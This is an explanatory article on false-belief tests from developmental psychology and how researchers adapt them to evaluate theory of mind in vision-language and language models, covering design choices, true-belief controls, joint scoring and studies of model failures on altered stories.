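# First- and second-order false-belief tests of vision-language models: what passing them shows

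## How a false-belief test works, and how it is given to a vision-language model

A false-belief test checks whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. The best-known version is a short puppet play from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to her own box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still thinks the marble is there. Anyone who answers with the marble's real location, the box, gets the question wrong.

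Psychologists devised these tests in the early 1980s to study theory of mind in children, meaning the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and to predict behaviour from them. Researchers now give the same tests to vision-language models, which are AI models that take images or video frames with text and answer in text. A model that names the basket has given the answer a four-year-old usually gives. It is harder to tell whether the model reached that answer by representing what Sally believes, and how much the answer shows about this depends heavily on how the researchers built the test.

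### Why the belief has to be false

The design of the false-belief test goes back to a 1978 debate over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff raised the question, and several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), replied that correct predictions of behaviour would not settle it.

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, make the same point with an example. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and watches somebody search for food. The observer expects the searcher to look in the basket. That prediction might be based on what the observer thinks the searcher believes, or simply on where the chocolate is. Both give the same answer when the searcher's belief is true, so we can tell which one the observer used only when the belief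 is false.

Because Sally's belief is false, a solver can't answer correctly by reporting where the object actually is. But it could still answer "basket" without any idea of Sally's mind, for example by always naming the place where the object started.

### The two classic forms, and how children do on them

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. The Sally-Anne test is a later, simplified version of this change-of-location task. Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two such sketches. According to the abstract reprinted in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the right place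 in both sketches, compared with 57% of four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of six-to-nine-year-olds. A child guessing between two places would get both sketches right a quarter of the time, so the youngest group did worse than chance.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith wanted a version simple enough for autistic children. They tested 61 children: 20 with autism, 14 with Down syndrome and 27 with no diagnosis. Besides the belief question, each child had to answer a reality question (where is the marble really?) and a memory question (where was it at the start?). A child who has forgotten where the marble started, or who missed the move, can give a wrong answer about Sally without having any trouble with beliefs. All the children answered both control questions correctly. The belief question was answered correctly by 23 of the 27 children with no diagnosis (85%), 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome (86%)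 and 4 of the 20 with autism (20%). Because the control questions had accounted for memory and attention to the story, Baron-Cohen and colleagues took the gap to reflect a specific difficulty with attributing beliefs.

The other classic form is the unexpected-contents task. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a version in which an experimenter opens an M&M box, shows the child that it holds a key, and asks what someone who has never looked inside would think is in there. The right answer is M&Ms. The other person's mistake comes from the label on the box, so the solver doesn't have to keep track of people leaving or objects moving. In a variant, the experimenter asks children what they themselves thought was in the box before it was opened, and younger children tend to get that wrong too.

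Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of both forms. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They scored reliably below chance up to about 41 months, reached 50% at about 44 months, and were reliably above chance from about 48 months. The below-chance scores reflect a systematic error, in which young children say that Maxi will look where the chocolate actually is. Distinguishing systematic error from guessing is also useful with models, since a score of 5% and a score of 50% call for different explanations.

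Bloom and German argue that a three-year-old's failure does not show that the child lacks a concept of belief, because the task demands several other things. The child has to follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They cite a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990, the "false photograph" task, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* also describes. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although no one in it holds a false belief. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task, which is much better evidence of a problem with beliefs in particular.

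Bloom and German conclude that success on the task is informative about a child or an animal, but that failure may not be. Success is harder to interpret in an AI model because, unlike a two-year-old, it may have been trained on text about the test. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) notes that language models now solve the written task, but that such stories are common in training text, so a model could be reproducing a memorised story or following a template for such stories. Researchers create new images and videos partly to avoid this problem.

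### The rule a solver has to follow

First-order tasks are about what a character believes about the world. One rule gives the right answers: update the character's belief only with events the character perceives.

To apply it, the solver keeps two records of where the marble is. The record of the world takes in every event. Sally's record takes in only what she perceives. Let *w*ₜ be the marble's location after event *t*, *b*ₜ the location Sally believes in, and *e*ₜ the change that event *t* makes to a location. Then:

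- *w*ₜ = *e*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁) for every event;
- *b*ₜ = *e*ₜ(*b*ₜ₋₁) if Sally perceives event *t*;
- *b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ if she does not.

*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) breaks the Sally-Anne scene into just two kinds of event, characters entering or leaving and characters placing objects in containers. Entrances and exits leave the marble where it is, but they determine who perceives the next placement. Event by event, the story runs like this:

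| Event | Does Sally perceive it? | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Yes | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | Yes | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | No | Box | Basket |
| Sally returns | Yes | Box | Basket |

Sally's record stops matching the world in the third row. Her return doesn't change it, because the marble is inside a container and she can't see it just by walking into the room. If she lifted the lid of the box, or if Anne told her about the move, her record would change to "box", so "perceives" has to cover hearing and being told as well as seeing. Anne was present throughout, so her record matches the world at every step. Second-order tasks, which ask what one person thinks another person believes, need a further record of what each character knows about the other's perceptions.

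The rule is simple once somebody has written the table, but most of the difficulty of a visual test is in filling in the second column.

### From frames and words to an answer

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models it tested take in a scene. The model turns each frame into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that encode parts of the picture, and turns the question and any accompanying description into text tokens of the same format. It joins the two into one sequence, which passes through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from other positions, so the word "Sally" in the question can pick up information from the part of a frame where Sally appears. The model then computes which word is most likely to come next, and it produces its answer one word at a time.

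In these experiments, the model gets a few still images in order and has to work out from the differences between them that somebody left or something moved.

### What the test designer has to choose

Anyone giving the Sally-Anne test to a vision-language model has to make several choices that hardly matter with children, including how to present the characters. Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference in children's results between dolls, storybook characters, people on video and people in the room. There is no reason to assume the same holds for models, and test designers have tried quite different media.

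Drawings are close to the material in the original children's tests. *CoMMET* (2026) bases its picture stories on a booklet task from developmental psychology, which covers a broader range of mental states than Sally-Anne does. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2016) had earlier used abstract scenes of eight images each, and asked who was mistaken and when, but not what the mistaken belief was. Photographs would look more like ordinary life, but Erdemann (2023), in *Recreating False-Belief Tests as Visual Question Answering Tasks*, argues that natural images are hard to adapt to a test's needs, and a designer who cannot adjust the images will struggle to balance them so that no accidental pattern reveals the answer. Erdemann instead used computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders.

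Grid worlds go further in the same direction, using flat maps, viewed from above, on which simple shapes move from square to square. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) staged the change-of-location task in one, with two agents named Red and Green, a ball, and a main room with three side rooms. Li and colleagues' GridToM test has two coloured triangles and three rooms with doors. A white triangle enters the red room while a yellow one looks on. The yellow triangle then goes into the green room, and the white one moves from the red room to the purple room. The question is where the yellow triangle believes the white one is. The answer is the red room if the yellow triangle shut its door, and the purple room if it left the door open. The scene looks nothing like real life, but it is always clear what each triangle could see.

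By contrast, MMToM-QA, a 2024 test by Chuanyang Jin and colleagues, uses 134 household videos of a person searching for everyday objects. Li and colleagues object that a viewer cannot tell from the video alone whether the person "saw" a plate on the way past. If it is uncertain what the person saw (the second column of the table), the correct answer is uncertain too, and a model might be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to belief.

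The tester also has to choose how many frames to show the model. GridToM videos run to about 40 frames, and Li and colleagues showed the models seven, of which four were key frames and three came from in between. Seven were enough because someone had picked the key frames. MMToM-QA videos average 1,462 frames, so seven evenly spaced frames would be more than 200 frames apart. A glance or the closing of a cupboard can easily happen between two of them, and a model can't fairly be faulted for missing an event if it never received the frame that shows it.

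The most important design choice is probably how much to describe in words as well as show. In Erdemann's test, the image shows a scene and sentences describe what happens afterwards, so the model reads about the events but does not see them. The small neural network that Erdemann trained on this material reached almost 98%, which shows that a network can learn the format from examples but is little evidence of how a model would do without such training. GridToM comes with a written description of the whole story. In the false-belief version, the description states that "the yellow agent cannot see anything happening outside the green room", so a model that reads it does not need to work out the line of sight. This is why Li and colleagues ran the same items in video-only, text-only and combined conditions. If a model passes only when it has the description, its success is evidence about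 how well it reads text.

The last choice is the form of the answer. GridToM and MMToM-QA both offer two options, as did 98% of the conditions in the children's studies that Wellman and colleagues examined. Two options make scoring easy, but random guessing scores 50% on average. Free-form answers are harder to guess correctly, but someone has to decide which answers are correct, and some models give no usable answer.

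### Why a failure may have little to do with belief

In a written Sally-Anne story, the sentence "While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to the box" identifies the people and objects, the order of events and Sally's absence. A model shown the story as frames has to infer all of this. It must recognise the marble, tell Sally from Anne, reconstruct the order of events from still images, and judge who saw what from positions, doors and lines of sight before it can apply the belief-update rule.

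Errors compound over these steps. If a model gets each of the three right 90% of the time, independently, it will have a correct account of the scene on only about 73% of items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), before it does any reasoning about belief.

The control for this is to ask about the scene itself, as Baron-Cohen and colleagues did with their reality and memory questions. Li and colleagues asked the models how many triangles there were, what colours they were, and which room each one entered. Humans answered 99.9% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 75.9% even with the written description available. The small model DeepSeek-VL2 scored 5.9% because 89.9% of its responses were invalid, so we can't learn much about its grasp of belief from its belief scores.

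Newer models also have trouble with the "who saw what" step. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine frontier models a perspective-taking task in which the solver's own view competes with another person's. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, they answered from their own view of the scene, the egocentric error, on 78% of trials. Step-by-step reasoning corrected this in several models. The task doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief, so the error can arise earlier, when the model works out what another person can see.

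Some models barely use the images. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) evaluated 16 models on a task in which partners coordinate through nonverbal signals, and varied the visual input the models received. Two 8-billion-parameter models showed different problems. MiniCPM behaved much the same whatever the visual input, apparently relying on expectations drawn from language, while InternVL produced better signals when the images were removed. Although the task is not a false-belief test, a model with either problem would do badly on a visual Sally-Anne test, however well it could reason about beliefs.

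### The true-belief control and the joint score

Scene questions help to interpret failures. Passes need a control too, because a model could pass by always naming the first location. That strategy fails in a true-belief control, a matched version of the story in which the character sees the change. Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box.

Child psychologists use the same control, although children sometimes fail it. Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues (2019), in *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, tested 73 children on a toy-based task that had seemed to show false-belief understanding before the age of four. They added a true-belief version and called performance on it crucial, because without it more right answers might only mean that the children were guessing differently. With this control, they found no evidence that the toy-based task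 revealed earlier understanding.

The two versions can be scored separately, but it is more telling to score them as a pair. The joint score is the share of matched pairs in which the solver gets both the false-belief item and its true-belief control right. Li and colleagues report it under the name "Both". Three rules that ignore Sally entirely would do as follows on two-option items:

| Fixed rule | False-belief items | True-belief controls | Average | Joint score |
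|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first location | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the last location | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess independently each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On false-belief items alone, the first rule looks like perfect theory of mind. The average is the same for all three rules. The joint score is zero for both fixed answers and 25% for guessing, because two independent guesses are both right with probability 0.5 × 0.5.

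A joint score cannot exceed the lower of the two separate scores, and it can fall far below both. A model that answers "first location" to both items in half the pairs and "last location" to both items in the other half scores 50% on each type of item, as a guesser would, but its joint score is 0%. A joint score well under the 25% expected from guessing therefore suggests that the model gives the same answer whether or not the character saw the move, and so isn't tracking what the character perceived.

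A high joint score is much harder to get by accident, but a solver can still earn one without referring to beliefs, by using whatever differs between the two versions of a story. In GridToM, the difference is whether the yellow triangle's door is open or shut, and the rule "first room if the door is shut, last room if it is open" scores 100% on the first-order pairs. Philosophers would disagree about whether following such a rule could amount to attributing a belief. A test designer can check whether a model depends on the rule by adding stories in which the door is shut but the yellow triangle learns of the move another way, such as by being told.

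## Second-order belief: the ice-cream van story and what it adds

People can be wrong about each other's beliefs as well as about the world. In 1985, two years after their Maxi task, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published the first test of whether a solver understands this. In the story, John is wrong about what Mary thinks, and the solver has to work out what John thinks she thinks.

### The story

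*Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) reprints the ice-cream van story. John and Mary are in the park one morning, and so is an ice-cream man with his van. Mary wants an ice cream but has left her money at home. The ice-cream man tells her she can fetch the money and buy one later, because he will be in the park all afternoon. Mary says she'll come back, and goes home.

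John is now alone in the park and is surprised to see the van leaving. The ice-cream man explains that there is nobody left to sell to, so he is going to try outside the church. On the way he passes Mary's house. She sees the van from her window and asks where he is going, and he tells her. John doesn't know that they have spoken.

After lunch John gets stuck on his homework and goes to Mary's house for help. Her mother says Mary has just gone out to get an ice cream. John runs off to look for her. Where does he think she has gone?

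| Event | Where the van is (or is heading) | Where Mary thinks it is | Where John thinks Mary thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice-cream man promises to stay in the park | Park | Park | Park |
| Mary goes home for her money | Park | Park | Park |
| The ice-cream man tells John he is moving to the church | Church | Park | Park |
| He tells Mary too, as he passes her house | Church | Church | Park |
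| Mary's mother tells John that Mary has gone for an ice cream | Church | Church | Park |

The right answer is the park, and only the last column gives it. A solver that reports where the van is will say the church. So will one that reports where John or Mary thinks it is, because the ice-cream man told John about the church and then told Mary.

The narrator makes the task easier by telling the child more than once that John doesn't know about Mary's conversation. In a silent film of the same story, the viewer would have to notice that John was nowhere near Mary's house when the van went past.

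### When children pass it

Perner and Wimmer tested children aged five to ten. *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) summarises their result as showing that children pass at about six or seven, which is two or three years after most children pass Sally-Anne. *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates for second-order false-belief tasks in general of roughly 65% at age seven and 100% at eleven.

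Kate Sullivan, Deborah Zaitchik and Helen Tager-Flusberg suspected that the van story was simply hard to follow, and in 1994 they published an easier one. Peter's mother has hidden a puppy in the basement as a birthday surprise, and tells him that she got him a toy. Peter goes to fetch his roller skates and finds the puppy, without his mother noticing. His grandmother then calls and asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting. Children have to say how his mother will answer, and the correct response is a toy. The preschoolers tested were between four years one month and five years three months old, and almost half of them answered correctly and could explain why.

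The puppy story is shorter than the ice-cream van story, with fewer characters, places and episodes, and its test question avoids the wording "thinks that she thinks". Before the belief question, the experimenter asks what the mother would say if Grandma asked whether Peter knows about his present, which may prompt the child. A weakness of the story is that the correct answer, "a toy", is what the mother told Peter, so a child could get it right by repeating her lie.

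We can't tell from people's explanations whether they do this. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan gave the puppy story and a similar one about a chocolate bar to 12 autistic people and 12 people with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had passed a first-order test. Seven of the autistic group and eight of the other group answered the belief question correctly in both stories. Nobody explained a correct answer by saying that the mother doesn't know what Peter knows. The most common explanation was the deception, for example that she wanted to surprise him. This is a sensible reason, but someone could give it without thinking about what the mother thinks Peter believes.

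Newer stories have not lowered the age at which children pass any further. Bianco and colleagues used their own second-order stories to test 59 Italian children aged five to eight, and every age group scored below chance when the story involved a false belief. However, children earned the point only if they also answered two control questions correctly, while chance was set at 50%, so the below-chance scores are weaker evidence of difficulty with false beliefs than they seem.

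### The update rule, one level up

For first-order belief, the solver changes Sally's record only with events that Sally perceives. The van story needs another record, for what John thinks Mary believes. Let *c*ₜ be the place where John thinks Mary thinks the van is after event *t*. Then:

- *c*ₜ = *p* if John learns at event *t* that Mary has learned that the van is at *p*;
- *c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ otherwise.

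The record starts at "park" because John was there when the ice-cream man made his promise to Mary. When the man tells John about the church, John learns something about the van but nothing about Mary, so the record stays the same. When the man tells Mary, her belief changes, but John isn't there to see it. His record would change only if he saw the two of them talking or heard about it afterwards. ("Learns" is slightly too strong, since a false report that Mary had heard the news would change John's record too.)

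Braüner and colleagues call this default persistence of beliefs a principle of inertia, and argue that in a second-order task it matters who applies it. The solver has to see that John applies it to Mary's belief, not just that John's own belief about Mary has had no reason to change. John thinks Mary hasn't heard that the van has moved, so he concludes that she still expects to find it in the park.

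Braüner and colleagues work through a second-order Sally-Anne task, in which Sally peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble. Anne doesn't realise this, so she thinks Sally will look in the basket. Their formal proof of the solution contains the whole proof for the ordinary Sally-Anne task, as Anne's reasoning about Sally. To connect the two levels, it uses one rule that the first-order proof doesn't need: if Anne believes certain premises, and a conclusion follows from them, then Anne believes the conclusion.

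A tester can also state the rule in the prompt. *DEL-ToM* (2025) has a language model go through a written story line by line, note how each line changes people's beliefs, and stop updating a chain of beliefs once someone in it has left too early to learn more. A pass with this prompt shows that the model can follow the rule when told to, but not that it would use the rule unprompted.

### What it demands of the solver

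The additional record has to be kept apart from the others, and this takes memory. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, suggest that a child without a ready-made rule has to go through a series of smaller steps. For the van story, these would be roughly:

1. Mary knows that the van is at the church.
2. John doesn't know that she knows.
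3. John knows that the ice-cream man told her he would stay in the park.
4. So John thinks she has gone to the park.

Each step is easy enough, but the child has to remember its result while working out the next one, and can forget it. In a test of this idea with 89 Turkish-speaking children aged four to eight, the best predictor of second-order performance was how well they did on a listening task that required them to process information in sequence as well as remember it. This correlation doesn't show that better memory would make a child pass.

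Sentence structure may also be an obstacle, since "Where does John think Mary thinks the van is?" puts one belief clause inside another. The same children also heard doubly nested phrases such as "the monkey that is pushing a sheep that is pushing a monkey". Those who understood these phrases better tended to do better on the second-order task, but the listening task was a stronger predictor.

Arslan and colleagues describe a study by Bart Hollebrandse, Angeliek van Hout and Petra Hendriks in which six- to nine-year-olds did worse on a second-order task that used few words than on a verbal one. Hollebrandse and colleagues concluded that words may help children keep track of the different beliefs. Words might help vision-language models in a similar way. If a model's second-order score drops when the tester removes the written description, the drop could be partly due to losing a convenient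 way of keeping the beliefs apart, and not only to misreading the frames.

### A new concept, or more load on the old one?

Psychologists disagree about why children pass second-order tasks later than first-order ones. On the conceptual-change view, which goes back to Perner and Wimmer, a child who passes Sally-Anne still has to discover that a belief can be about another belief. On the complexity-only view, the child already has that concept but fails because the story is long, the sentences are hard and there is too much to remember.

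The puppy story is the main evidence for the complexity-only view. Nearly half of a group of four- and five-year-olds passed this simpler story, so much of the delay on the van story must have come from that story's complexity. The rest still failed. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan attribute those failures to load as well, since even the puppy story is much longer than a first-order one. That could be right, but the same failures would be expected if some of the children lacked the concept.

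Braüner and colleagues defend a version of the conceptual-change view. They argue that the further rule in their proof marks a real change, because beliefs become objects that the child can put inside one another. They also suspect that a child who has the rule has everything needed for third- and fourth-order beliefs, and is held back only by load. They admit that this is hard to test, because the load rises so quickly with each level. The proof shows what a correct derivation has to contain, but not whether children reason by anything like it. The evidence on both sides is also thin. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015) point out in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* that it comes from just two stories, the ice-cream van and the puppy.

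When a model passes first-order items and fails second-order ones, the cause may be the load of following a longer story rather than the second-order reasoning itself. A tester could partly test this by padding the first-order stories until they have as many events and characters as the second-order ones. If the model fails the padded stories too, load is the likelier explanation.

### When the two answers coincide

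In the ordinary Sally-Anne story, "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is worded as a second-order question but has the same answer as "Where will Sally look?" Anne moved the marble herself and knows that Sally was out, so she is right about what Sally believes, and the answer to both questions is the basket. A solver can therefore ignore the words "does Anne think" and still answer correctly.

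A story can test whether a solver represents Anne's belief about Sally's belief only if Anne is wrong about what Sally believes. First-order tests make Sally's belief false for the same reason.

Three kinds of story in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) show the difference. In each, the milk starts in the fridge and Anne moves it to the pantry. All containers are transparent, so anyone who walks into the kitchen sees where the milk is.

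| Story | Where the milk is | Where Sally will look | Where Anne thinks Sally will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally stays and watches | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Sally leaves before the move | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |
| Sally leaves before the move, then returns after Anne has left | Pantry | Pantry | Fridge |

The first- and second-order questions have different answers only in the story where Sally returns unseen. A model that treats every second-order question as a first-order one still gets two of the three stories right, so a score of 67% on a balanced mixture of these stories would not be evidence of second-order reasoning.

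A model could get a perfect score on all three stories without tracking beliefs, because the rule "fridge if Sally ever left, otherwise pantry" produces every answer in the last column. This may partly explain why the small neural networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues trained often did better on the second-order question than on the first-order one, whereas people find the second-order question harder. A fourth story, in which Sally leaves and comes back while Anne is still in the kitchen, would rule out this shortcut. Anne would then know that Sally has seen the milk, so the correct answer would be the pantry.

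The grid world in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* properly separates second-order from first-order belief, although the models received it as a written account of the moves. Green puts the ball in Room 2 while Red watches. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball to Room 3. So far this is a first-order task. Green then goes into Room 2 and shuts the door, so Green doesn't see Red walk into Room 3 and find the ball. Red now believes the ball is in Room 3, but Green thinks Red still believes it is in Room 2.

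Green also knows where the ball really is. This matters because if Green thought it was in Room 2, "Room 2" would be the answer to a plain first-order question about Green. Braüner and colleagues found that in all four of the best-known second-order tasks, the person who is mistaken about someone else's belief knows the facts. They called this puzzling because the solver doesn't need this information to derive the answer. But it does rule out the shortcut of answering a first-order question instead, and *Being deceived information asymmetry in second order false belief* (2020) later argued that it plays an important role in how the tasks work.

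A story with only two places can't have three different answers for reality, first-order belief and second-order belief. In the van story, the first two are both "church", so a child who wrongly answers "church" to the second-order question could be giving either the van's real location or the first-order belief. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) adds a third place to separate these mistakes. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box and doesn't notice him watching through the window. Later, when both children are out, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The chocolate is now on the TV stand, Murat thinks it's in the toy box, and Ayla thinks he thinks it's in the drawer.

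They also used stories about a bake sale with three possible answers, and analysed answers from 72 Dutch children aged five and six across the two types of story. Only 17% of the answers were correct, but this leaves out seven children who got both of their items right. Including them would raise the figure to about 25%. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched the first-order belief and 29% matched reality. Most of the mistakes therefore came from children who were reasoning about beliefs but stopped one level short. Those children would pass a "second-order" item in which Anne had watched everything.

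### A checklist for second-order items

A sound item gives different answers for reality, first-order belief and second-order belief, or comes with other items that separate them. In practice, a test designer can check the following:

- Anne is wrong about what Sally believes, so the second-order answer differs from the first-order one.
- Anne knows where the object is, so her own belief about the world doesn't give the second-order answer away.
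- The story has three possible answers. If it has only two, the test also includes first-order false-belief items, to tell someone who reports reality from someone who reports Sally's belief.
- Each story has a matched version in which Anne sees Sally find out. The right answer then changes, and the joint score catches a solver who always names the first location, a rule that would otherwise pass the van, the grid world and the three-place chocolate story.
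- Sally's comings and goings don't predict the answer by themselves.
- Control questions cover each link in the chain: where the object is, whether Sally knows, and whether Anne knows that Sally knows.

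## Written false-belief stories and what small changes to them revealed

A vision-language model contains a language model, which takes in the question and produces the answer. If the language model can already answer written false-belief stories, it may use the same method when pictures are added. Since early 2023, researchers have studied that method mostly by changing a story slightly and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should.

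### Forty tasks of eight stories each

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven language models 40 newly written tasks, half of them unexpected-contents tasks and half change-of-location tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and one in which she phones a friend to say what she has found (chocolate).

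Each false-belief story comes with three true-belief controls. In these, Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is really in the bag and she believes it. Kosinski then made a second version of each of the four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped, for a total of eight. A model passed the task only if it completed both sentences correctly in all eight stories, 16 answers in total.

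The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks (90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the change-of-location tasks). GPT-3.5 and the slightly older davinci-003 passed 20%, and the smallest and oldest models passed none. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in these models as a by-product of learning language.

This scoring is much stricter than marking only the false-belief story, as Kosinski did in a first version of the paper. In that version, davinci-003 passed 90% of the tasks. Its score fell to 60% when the stories were rewritten to remove unintended clues, and to 20% when the controls were added. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. The final version, published in 2024, kept the stricter rule. A model that always repeats the label fails the controls, and one that guesses between two words would get all 16 answers right about once in 65,000 tries.

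Requiring all 16 answers to be correct also gives low scores to models that get most answers right. A model that gets each answer right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 19% of the tasks, so davinci-003's 20% doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds is also loose, because the children in the underlying studies didn't need 16 correct answers to pass.

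### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories from Kosinski's first version and changed each in four ways. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Ullman tested davinci-003, which the paper calls GPT-3.5, and recorded how likely the model was to continue a sentence about the character's belief with each candidate word.

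| Story | What Ullman changed | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | Chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
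| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | Basket | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Basket | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

In the first row, the update rule for first-order belief clearly implies that Sam believes the bag holds popcorn, because she can see the popcorn when she finds the bag. The contradictory label gives her no good reason to change her mind. The model answered as if the bag were still opaque.

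The result depended on the sentence the model had to complete. When it had to fill in what Sam, who is delighted with her find, loves eating, the model preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, and later traced the difference to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". Since a stray space can change the answer, we can't rely much on any single right or wrong answer from this model.

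Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answered a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but failed completely on 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorised the times tables rather than mastered 99% of multiplication.

Kosinski replied, fairly, that eight examples from two tasks aren't enough to measure how often a model fails. To address this, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's original stories for *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.) On the unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right 18.8% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models were consistently naming the label rather than answering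 at random.

GPT-4's failure here is striking because it did so well on Kosinski's controls. It usually answered correctly when Sam opened the bag and looked inside, but not when Sam could see through the bag. The eight matched stories rule out many shortcuts, but a model that passes them may still be using one that another variation would expose.

### Is the mistake about belief?

Kosinski's other reply was that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, a gap in physical common sense rather than theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one missing inference at a time. They used 14 stories and sampled GPT-4's answer to each 20 times.

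| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |

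Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's version of the reply. Stating that the character looked helped, and stating that she recognised what she saw helped most. The "label" and "visualises" versions show that the extra length and the mention of a mental state account for only part of the gain. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents.

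It is debatable whether this excuses the model's error. Once a story says that she recognises what is inside, there isn't much left to infer about her belief. GPT-4 failed to infer that she knew what she could see, and that inference is arguably part of theory of mind, since deciding what a character believes requires working out what she has noticed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) are more lenient in *Understanding Large Language Models*, pointing out that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag and attributing many of the errors to a limited model of the world. If they are right, a vision-language model should do better on such stories. But GPT-4 did no better after being told that anyone could see inside, so I doubt that unfamiliarity with clear plastic is the main problem.

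The reply also covers only some of Ullman's changes. A reader needs no knowledge of plastics or glass to see that Mark, who put the cat in the box, will think it is there. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a related mistake in a newer model, OLMo 2 13B. When they asked about the character who moves the object, and so always knows where it is, the model's answers still shifted with what the *other* character knew.

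### Stories chosen to make a model fail

Ullman wrote the altered stories by hand. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a program that generates them. The program tracks where everything is and what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, so it can compute the right answers itself. Characters can enter, leave, move things, talk, watch in secret, or miss an event because they are looking at their phones. A search procedure extends each story a few actions at a time and favours the versions on which the target model does worst.

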